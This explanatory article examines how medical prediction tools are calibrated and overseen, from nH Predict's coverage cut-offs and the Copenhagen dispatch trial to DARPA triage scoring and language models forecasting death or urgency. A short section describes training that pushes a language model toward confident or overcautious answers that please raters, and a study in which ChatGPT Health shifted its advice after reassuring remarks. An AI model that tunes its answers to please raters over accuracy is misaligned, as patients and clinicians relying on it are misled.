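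The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired NaviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. A NaviHealth doctor had cited that estimate when concluding that she no longer qualified for care. According to her medical notes, she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

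A length-of-stay forecast is calibrated if, for example, patients forecast to stay 17 days do stay 17 days on average. NaviHealth has published no studies of nH Predict's accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would be a bad basis for deciding when to stop paying, because some patients stay longer than average, as an example with ten hypothetical patients who have the same forecast shows.

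| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of care needed | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 36 |
| Days paid for, with a cut-off at 17 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Days of needed care lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 19 |

The ten patients need 170 days in total, so the forecast of 17 is right on average. But if coverage ends on day 17, four of them lose a total of 36 days of care they need. The forecast is also out of date by then, because the four patients still there need an average stay of 26 days, which makes the best estimate for them nine more days.

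The same forecast does little harm if day 17 is only when a nurse checks on the patients. By then six have gone home, and the nurse finds that the other four still need care. The dispute over nH Predict is therefore mostly about whether UnitedHealth used the predicted date to prompt a review or to end payment.

Another weakness of the records behind the forecast is that they show how long patients stayed, not how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave early because they can't afford to stay or have poor insurance. A model trained on their stays will underestimate how long similar patients need to stay.

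Cut-offs could make this worse. If the ten patients above all left when payment ended, their average recorded stay would be 13.4 days. A model retrained on those records would set the next cut-off at 13.4 days, and six of ten similar patients would lose care. Retraining again the same way would lower the cut-off to about 11.6 days, and seven would lose care. NaviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, but it has not disclosed whether these include patients whose stays it cut short.

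### Staff targets and the 1% rule

On paper, NaviHealth's staff have more freedom than the UK's liver doctors, who cannot move a patient up the list. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, use nH Predict to help set dates for reviewing each patient. They can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, and only these doctors can deny coverage. The company says the doctors do this without relying on nH Predict.

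Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 managers expected each coordinator to keep patients' combined days within 3% of the model's total. In 2023 the target was less than 1%. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her partly for missing the target. She and two others said that doctors refused most of their requests to extend a stay. That is hard to reconcile with the company's account that coordinators could approve extensions themselves.

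NaviHealth confirmed the target but said it was one of several measures, used company-wide data and did not apply to individual patients. Such a target does not by itself require anyone to lose care, because if the forecasts are right on average, patients who leave early offset those who stay late, as in the example.

For one employee, though, 1% is a very narrow margin. A case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had a caseload of 27 patients, or about 50 a month if each stayed 17 days. If those patients varied as much as the ten in the table, a manager who let everyone stay exactly as long as necessary would still exceed the target by chance in more than 40% of months. Someone judged against that target has a reason to shorten the longest stays, whether or not the patients are ready to go home.

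A training document also told case managers that if a nursing home said a patient was not safe to leave, they should reply that the forecast already allowed for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the aim was to get nursing homes to provide evidence. In 2021, employees complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, after coordinators had recommended that the patients stay. A supervisor replied that one doctor wasn't necessarily reading everything the coordinators wrote.

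These documents and interviews are good evidence that managers discouraged staff from departing from the forecast. They do not show how many patients lost care they were entitled to, which would require comparing the denials with the patients' conditions.

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to testimony published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The rise coincided with the use of nH Predict. But these were refusals of prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before care begins, and the model's main use was in deciding when to review stays already under way. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on the model to refuse prior authorization. It also says that coordinators have not used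 the model for any part of reviewing prior authorization requests since May 2023, which implies that they did before. The model could have contributed to the rise, but so could stricter rules unrelated to it.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023, his family and the family of another patient who had died sued on behalf of everyone who had lost coverage through nH Predict. Other patients and families joined later. They allege that the company used the model in place of doctors.

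In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise, so the court does not have to decide whether the forecasts were accurate or whether each patient still needed care.

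A March 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated its coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the model's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts will have trouble checking the forecasts themselves. The plaintiffs could still obtain any internal accuracy tests, because the order covers documents that analyze the model. The order leaves for later whether the model made coverage decisions.

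In the latest dispute, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because it did not include the review by professionals that the company had promised. On that theory, a member could be owed money even if the denial was medically correct. On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense that courts can't second-guess prices filed with regulators, and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts.

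Georgetown Law's tracker for the case lists 49 major filings up to September 18, 2026. None is a ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts or a decision to let the case proceed for all affected members. The claim that nH Predict replaced doctors therefore remains an allegation.

### The 90% error rate

The best-known number in the case, nH Predict's alleged 90% error rate, is also one of the weakest. The Hospitalist reports that the lawsuit bases this rate on its claim that reviewers reverse about 90% of the denials that patients appeal. The lawsuit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

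If 100,000 patients lose coverage, 0.2% of them appeal, and 90% of the appeals succeed, there are 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials in general. But some of the sickest patients have nobody to help them appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, because reviewers judge whether the patient still qualifies for care, not whether the model estimated the average stay correctly.

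The lawsuit's 0.2% figure is also doubtful. Ross and Herman report that Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage in 2022. If that were 0.2% of all such decisions, there would have been over 113 million decisions in a program with about 31 million members. The figure must describe something else, or a much smaller group of patients.

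Losing an appeal doesn't show that a denial was right, either. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost two appeals, but a federal judge then ruled that UnitedHealthcare should have paid for her whole stay. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever, was taken to hospital the next day, and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis.

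Independent doctors could measure the error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The federal health department's inspector general did this for prior authorization requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers denied in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% had met Medicare's rules. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023 and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The years differ and neither figure is specific to nH Predict, but the gap suggests that the reversal rate on appeal can be much higher than the error rate among all denials.

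### What the laws require

Laws that require a human decision can differ in what they demand. A law may require a person's signature on a denial, which a doctor can provide without reading the file. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. A law may instead require that the person have the authority to override the score. Testing the score's accuracy is a separate requirement, since a person with full authority may still trust an inaccurate score.

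| | Start date | Person with power to depart from the score | Human signature | Accuracy testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | January 1, 2024 | Yes, in effect | Yes, for medical denials | No |
| California's SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for medical denials | Periodic review, with no set standard |
| FDA guidance on decision support | January 2026 (current version) | No, but doctors must be able to check the reasoning | No | Only for software regulated as a medical device |
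| EU AI Act, emergency triage | December 2, 2027, under a 2026 agreement | Yes | No | Yes, with measures the developer chooses |

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical need on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but may not end care because of that prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. A doctor or another suitable professional must also review any denial on medical grounds. A judge had already ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* in 1987 that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment and that blanket rules could not replace it.

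These rules would forbid cutting off all ten patients in the example on day 17 without examining them, but an insurer could still use a badly calibrated model to decide whom to review first. A violation is also hard to prove if a doctor signed the denial and cited Medicare's criteria, because the file may not show how much the forecast influenced the decision.

California's SB 1120 applies to health plans and insurers that use AI to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law also bars insurers from relying solely on group data, such as a forecast based on similar past patients. Insurers must periodically review how their tools perform, but the law sets no minimum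 accuracy and does not mention calibration. It probably would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, since federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on applying this exemption is more permissive than its 2022 guidance, for example toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. The FDA treats software for urgent decisions more strictly, because a doctor may not have time to check the basis for its advice.

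The exemption requires that a doctor be able to disagree with the software, even if the hospital does not let the doctor act on that disagreement. Exempt software needs no FDA review of its accuracy, although the guidance recommends telling users how the developer validated it. Ross and Herman point out that insurers' tools for payment decisions get no such review either.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that triage emergency patients, rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and must know that people tend to trust machines too much. Hospitals and emergency services must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but they may choose the measure, so a developer could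 report a high AUROC without reporting calibration.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as triage.

The European wording comes closest to addressing the problem at NaviHealth, where coordinators had the authority to approve longer stays but had reason to fear using it. But none of these provisions mentions performance targets, so an employer could give its staff full power to reverse a score and still judge them on how rarely they do.

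## Emergency calls in Copenhagen and machine triage of mass casualties

Unlike naviHealth's coordinators, who had reason to follow their software even when they disagreed with it, emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen were free to ignore theirs. The Copenhagen software analyzed calls as they happened and warned dispatchers of likely cardiac arrests. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but in a randomized trial, seeing the warnings did not clearly help them recognize more.

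In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and brain damage begins within minutes. A bystander can keep some blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) until an ambulance arrives. Many callers start CPR only when a dispatcher tells them to, so the dispatcher first has to recognize the arrest. Recognition also determines which crew the dispatcher sends, according to *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017). *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that dispatchers miss up to 25% of arrests during the first call.

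*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how the Copenhagen software works. A neural network turns the speech into text, and a second program uses the text to estimate the probability that the call concerns a cardiac arrest. It updates this estimate every second, using everything said so far. When the probability passes a threshold, a warning appears on the dispatcher's screen without an explanation.

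The developers first tried the model on 108,607 past calls. It detected 84.1% of the arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers had. It gave a false warning on 2.7% of the other calls, a slightly higher rate than the dispatchers'.

### The randomized trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 16-month test of the same model on live calls, starting in September 2018. Whenever the model flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, the call was randomly assigned to either show the dispatcher a warning or not. Dispatchers who accepted a warning were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately.

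The trial randomized 5,242 calls. Of these, 4,283 turned out not to involve a confirmed cardiac arrest, and the researchers excluded another 305 for reasons such as CPR already being under way. That left 654 arrests.

| | Warning shown | Warning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the warning | 83 s | 80 s |
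| Average time to recognition | 103 s | 102 s |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 s | 149 s |

The difference in recognition, 2.6 percentage points, was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the warnings helped, though it doesn't show that they were useless. Survival was not among its outcomes.

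The model did about as well on live calls as it had on recordings. It detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% recognized by dispatchers. It processed only three quarters of the center's calls because the servers were too small.

### Why the warnings changed so little

The trial counted only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers who saw no warning recognized 90.5% of those. Warnings could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if dispatchers had always followed them. But the researchers had planned the size of the trial around a ten-point difference, taken from the study of recordings. If the warnings had prevented half of the misses, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding no significant difference.

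The warnings also came late, but this can't be the main explanation, because dispatchers hardly used the time they had. They took an average of 20 seconds to recognize an arrest after a visible warning and 22 seconds after one hidden from them. The timing of the warnings varied widely, so some probably appeared after the dispatcher had already recognized the arrest.

In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognize a cardiac arrest despite the warning on the screen. Dispatchers had reason to doubt the warnings, because only 17.8% were correct, compared with 55.8% of their own suspicions. Alarm fatigue seems a less likely cause than on hospital wards, because the whole center received only about five warnings a day. A dispatcher who hears a caller say that the patient is breathing, and sees an unexplained warning, may trust the caller.

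Whether dispatchers should have acted on the warnings depends on how much harm a false alarm does. According to Blomberg and colleagues, acting on every warning in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances per additional arrest. Many people would accept that if the city has ambulances to spare, particularly since dispatchers would also have recognized the other arrests sooner.

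A calibrated probability might have helped dispatchers decide how much to trust a warning, since one at 80% deserves more trust than one at 10%. But the article reports accuracy only at the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model's higher probabilities were reliable.

Better recognition alone would not have ensured CPR instructions, since dispatchers who saw the warning recognized 296 arrests but started instructions in only 206 calls. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the warnings they saw and applied that to calls without one, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

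Training may achieve as much as the software. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a study by Hardeland and others in which education, simulations and feedback raised recognition from 89% to 95% and cut delayed recognition from 21% to 6%. It also notes that under 2021 European guidelines, dispatch centers should consider artificial intelligence for this task. The 2025 review lists AI-assisted dispatch among technologies that have improved bystander response and survival worldwide, but the Copenhagen trial does not support that claim.

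### Sorting casualties

A dispatcher can usually send help to every caller. After an explosion or earthquake, there may be more casualties than medics, who have to decide whom to leave for later. Under START, a common American protocol, responders tell casualties who can walk to gather in one place, and give them green tags. They check the breathing, circulation and mental state of the rest. A casualty who does not breathe even after a responder opens the airway gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help. Very fast breathing, poor circulation or failure to follow simple commands means a red tag, for immediate treatment. Everyone else gets a yellow tag and waits.

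The triage check takes about a minute. A nurse who doubts an alert on a hospital ward can repeat the measurements or call a colleague, but a responder who has moved on may not get back to a wrongly tagged casualty in time. Robots could in principle do some of the triage. *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020) cites early research by Chang and others on whether robots could measure the vital signs required.

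### Matching a machine to a human decision-maker

Experienced medics often disagree about whom to treat first. In the Moment, a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency, tries to build software that decides as a particular kind of person would. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested the idea on 62 written triage scenarios. Each offers several defensible choices, which cognitive scientists labeled as high or low on one or more of six attributes:

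- following protocol even when an exception looks sensible;
- fairness, meaning that friendship, group and status do not count;
- avoiding risk;
- staying with the current patient;
- moral desert, which favors patients who behaved well;
- utilitarianism, which aims at the best total result.

The researchers described an attribute to a language model and told the model to decide as someone high or low in that attribute would. In the full method, the model answered five times under the intended instruction and five times under the opposite one. A choice gained a vote each time the model picked it under the intended instruction and lost a vote each time the model picked it under the opposite one.

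The best model, the larger of two versions of Llama 2, picked the intended choice 83.0% of the time for high settings and 86.4% for low ones. Without instructions, it did so about half the time. Another model, Falcon, stayed near half even with the full method. All four models tested date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of these percentages matters less than what they measure.

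The scores measure agreement with the scenario writers' labels, not survival. The researchers averaged over attributes, so three scenarios about protocol counted as much as 21 about utilitarianism. Even when a choice wins nearly all the votes, the votes show how consistently the model follows its instructions, not how likely the decision is to be right.

If experts disagree, there may be no right answer against which to check the software's probability. Calibration could still mean that when the software gives a choice a 70% probability, about 70% of medics would make the same choice. Testing that would require many medics to judge each scenario, but the writer supplied the labels and at least one other researcher reviewed them.

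A model that closely matches a human decision-maker is not always desirable. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates a model set to high moral desert that prioritizes a person who tried to stop a thief over the thief, because that person has more "moral merit". The Geneva Conventions, however, allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Setting a model to high utilitarianism avoids that conflict, but saving the most people requires accurate estimates of each patient's chance of survival, which the setting does not provide.

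Later work has kept the same approach. *DecisionFlow* (2025) applies another method to the six attributes, and *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applies the approach to insurance instead of triage.

### Robots that assess the injured

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, teams send drones and ground robots into staged disasters to assess how badly people are hurt. Actors and mannequins play the casualties, and the organizers know their injuries, which makes the assessments easier to check. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes one entry, which uses models trained on pictures and text to identify injuries from several camera views and sound. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes another, which combines uncertain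 readings from many sensors into probabilities.

In the 2025 event, the team DART scored 728 points and RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, came second with 630, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. A team's score was the number of injury details it got right minus penalties for wrong reports. Without knowing the maximum possible score, readers can't convert these totals into a rate of correct assessments.

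Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that the team RoboScout won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in Texas in November 2026. In the scenario, a tornado had struck an outdoor market, leaving 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars and on the ground. The team used custom drones and three four-legged Spot robots, and received $1.5 million.

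The final tested robots alone and then together with medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out the scoring for the joint part. Half the weight went to how quickly and accurately the machines found casualties and gave them a first triage category, 30% to evacuation decisions, and 20% to the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated before their simulated deaths. Teams got 15 extra points if the machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time. None of the listed measures covers what a machine should do when a medic disagrees with it.

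The robots also earned no points for stating how sure they were. Accurate probabilities could still help a team, because teams lost points for false reports. If a wrong report loses as many points as a correct one earns, a robot should report a casualty only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The events are also too small to check such probabilities well. The field tests in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework* had 20 casualties. A perfectly calibrated system that is 80% sure of each assessment would get between 13 and 19 right in about 95% of such tests. A system that is right only 70% of the time would usually score in the same range. Repeating the exercise would add data, but only on staged injuries. Gaus, a member of the Maryland team, says in the university's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss casualties unlike those in their training data, such as people half buried in rubble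 or missing a limb.

Some projects keep the decision with people. *ATRACT* (2026) combines drone video with heart and breathing rates from sensors that soldiers wear, and passes the result to a human to assess remotely.

### A scoring rule that punished honest probabilities

A separate part of the challenge uses records of real trauma patients from two hospital systems. Programs predict which patients will receive life-saving interventions, such as a blood transfusion or a breathing tube. The 2025 rules from DARPA (2025) defined each answer as a probability between 0 and 1, so this was a chance to test calibration on real patients. The scoring formula defeated it. For an answer q, a program earned

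w × (1 − y − q)²,

where y is 1 if the patient later got the treatment and 0 otherwise. The weight w was larger for rare events, to stop programs from ignoring them. For transfusions in one hospital system, it was 275.73 when the patient got blood and 25.65 when the patient did not. The following points are calculated for a patient with a 10% chance of a transfusion.

| Program's answer | Points if transfused | Points if not | Average points |
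|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| 0.1 (the true chance) | 2.8 | 20.8 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.9 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 275.7 | 0 | 27.6 |

The best answer is to give the transfusion a probability of 1, although nine in ten such patients will not get one. If the true chance is below about 8.5%, the best answer is 0. An honest probability strictly between 0 and 1 is never best. If the rules had deducted the ordinary unweighted squared error, (y − q)², the best answer in this example would have been 0.1.

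DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* reports that the winning team scored 77.39 out of 100. Two teams scored exactly 50.00, the score a program would get by answering 0 for every patient. The results show that the leading programs could separate patients who would get a treatment from those who would not, but a team would have lost points for reporting honest probabilities.

DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) replaced this formula for the final. In one task, programs use the first data from before the patient reaches the hospital to predict treatments up to four hours after arrival. The score depends only on how the programs rank patients and times, so dividing every probability by ten would not change it. In another task, a program assigns medical resources among several casualties in a simulated disaster, with no human input allowed.

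That is close to the robot's choice in *I, Robot*, but the model still predicts which treatment a patient received, not how much the patient benefited from it. A patient who bled to death before anyone could start a transfusion counts as not having had one. The records also come from trauma care in two hospital systems, where doctors rarely have to choose among dozens of casualties at once, so the records can't show whom medics should treat first when there is too little blood for everyone.

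## Language models that judge urgency and predict survival

The rules of DARPA's data competition specified which treatments each program had to predict. A general-purpose language model, a program trained to continue text, has no set prediction task until a user types a question. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI count reported in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Researchers have also given language models hospital records and asked them to predict which patients would die.

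### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask for a number, and the model writes, say, "20%".

The second way is to read the probabilities the model computes as it writes. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can ask whether the patient will die and look up the probability of "yes". If "yes" has 6%, "no" has 4% and other tokens share the rest, the researcher usually counts only the two answers and records 6 out of 10, or 60%. *TRIAGE* (2026) prefers this method for predicting deaths in hospital, partly because it gives finer-grained scores. Among 3,228 patients, the token probability took 1,375 different values with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 137 with Qwen3-14B.

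The third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so 100 runs might give "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times.

The three methods can give different figures for the same patient. A written number reflects how people write about risk, including their preference for round figures. A token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, rather than how patients fare. The count of answers across repeated runs depends on temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At temperature T, the software raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. If "yes" has a probability of 60%, its odds are 1.5, and at a temperature of 1 about 60 of 100 runs give "yes". For the same patient at a temperature of 0.2, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and about 88 of 100 runs give "yes".

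Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning concludes that the patient will die, the token probability of "yes" is close to 100%, even if the case looked balanced at first. Running the model repeatedly can reveal uncertainty because the reasoning varies between runs, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will still look certain.

### Training to please raters

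In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a passage of a certain kind continues with "died" 20% of the time, a model that gives "died" a probability q has an average penalty of

−0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.2. This stage therefore favors calibrated probabilities, though what they match is the frequency of words in text.

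Companies then train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B the other 40% gives raters the answer they prefer in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always writes A does so in 60% of cases. The training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, even though the raters were divided. Developers usually limit how far this stage can move the model, which weakens the effect. OpenAI reported in 2023 that later training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated on exam questions.

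Ratings could also distort written estimates. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to state high confidence, and if they like cautious medical advice, it learns to send more people to a doctor.

### Forecasts of death and survival

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on the hospital discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer. Of 5,666 test records, 912 (16%) belonged to patients who died within 90 days. The researchers used the probability the model assigned to the answer token that meant death as the risk score, and counted a score of at least 50% as a prediction of death. In some tests, they also showed the model five other patients and their outcomes.

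| What the model received | AUROC | Patients predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, first wording of the question | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Summary, second wording | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Summary and five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| Summary and five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Summary, second wording, threshold fitted to past patients | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% |
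| No model: predict that everyone survives | 0.5 | 0% | 83.6% |

Wording affected the level of the model's scores far more than how well it ranked patients, where the effect was modest. With the first wording, the model gave 69% of patients a score of 50% or more, so the average score was at least 34%, twice the actual death rate. Showing the model random patients as examples worked about as well as showing it similar ones, which is supposed to imitate a doctor's memory of earlier cases. The model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples, which suggests that the examples mainly taught it that death was uncommon.

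The model's probabilities were poor even with examples of similar patients. The average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) fell from 0.227 with the summary alone to 0.144 when the examples were added. Giving every patient the average death rate for their type of cancer would have produced a smaller gap, about 0.13. A doctor who needed a probability would have done better to use that average, although the model ranked patients fairly well.

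Recalibration on local patients can correct much of this error. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, which used data on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukemia, the language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. After recalibration, their errors were comparable to those of the best conventional models. But each correction applies only to the model and prompt wording it was fitted to. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* also found that predictions of death in intensive care after a brain hemorrhage varied substantially with how researchers worded the question.

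*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest model in these studies, on short descriptions of patients with five types of cancer from two collections of American records. The study compared its survival forecasts with those of conventional models trained on the same records. For prostate cancer in one collection, the language model's average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for the conventional model. But the language model was worse at ranking patients by how long they would survive in all ten combinations of cancer and collection. In the same prostate group, it correctly picked which of two patients would die first about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the conventional model.

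The researchers also checked calibration over time. If survival forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of patients die while their forecast chance of still being alive is between 90% and 100%, another tenth while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on. GPT-5.6-Sol failed this test in all ten combinations according to the article's results section, but in eight according to its discussion. The conventional models passed in at least five. The language model underestimated survival more the further ahead it forecast, which could lead a patient to give up on treatment or plans too early.

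Repeated runs did not reveal this. When the researchers ran the model three times, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by about 0.23 years. The model's average error in the same collection was 2.35 years for lung cancer and 5.5 years for prostate cancer, so anyone who took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have been far too confident.

Comparisons with clinicians are rarer. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous loss of blood flow after bleeding around the brain. The model wrongly rated fewer patients as low risk, but only because it gave fewer patients that rating overall. It slightly overestimated risk in the later phases, and its net benefit was similar to the specialists' at low and moderate thresholds. *Large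 language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* reported that earlier GPT models did worse than locally trained models.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Their log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 30 medical scenarios and varied them to make 960 questions. Each scenario had one version with test results and vital signs and one without, and each version had 16 variants that differed in the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone close to the patient had played down the symptoms.

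The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room immediately. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency, and for half the cases they accepted either of two neighboring levels.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6%). This became the study's best-known result, but it rests on only two scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, for the other five. When the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot got all 128 answers right. The error rate across all six scenarios is 17%, and it would change with a different choice of emergencies. The test shows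 that the chatbot can miss an emergency that is still developing, but not how often this happens to real users.

The opposite error was common too. When patients could safely stay at home, 65% of the answers were to see a doctor. The rate was 34% with test results and 95% without them, and most people at home have no test results.

Each answer also included a stated confidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that it averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and that within a given case it did not predict which answers were correct. Like score C in the opening example, the stated confidence was roughly right on average (about 79%, when about 81% of answers were acceptable) but almost useless for telling good advice from bad.

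Details that should have mattered little sometimes changed the advice. In the cases with two acceptable levels, the chatbot departed from its usual answer 13.3% of the time when a friend or relative made a reassuring remark, compared with 3.3% otherwise. In one case about suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results.

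OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics. The researchers did instruct the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

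### The same cases in other formats

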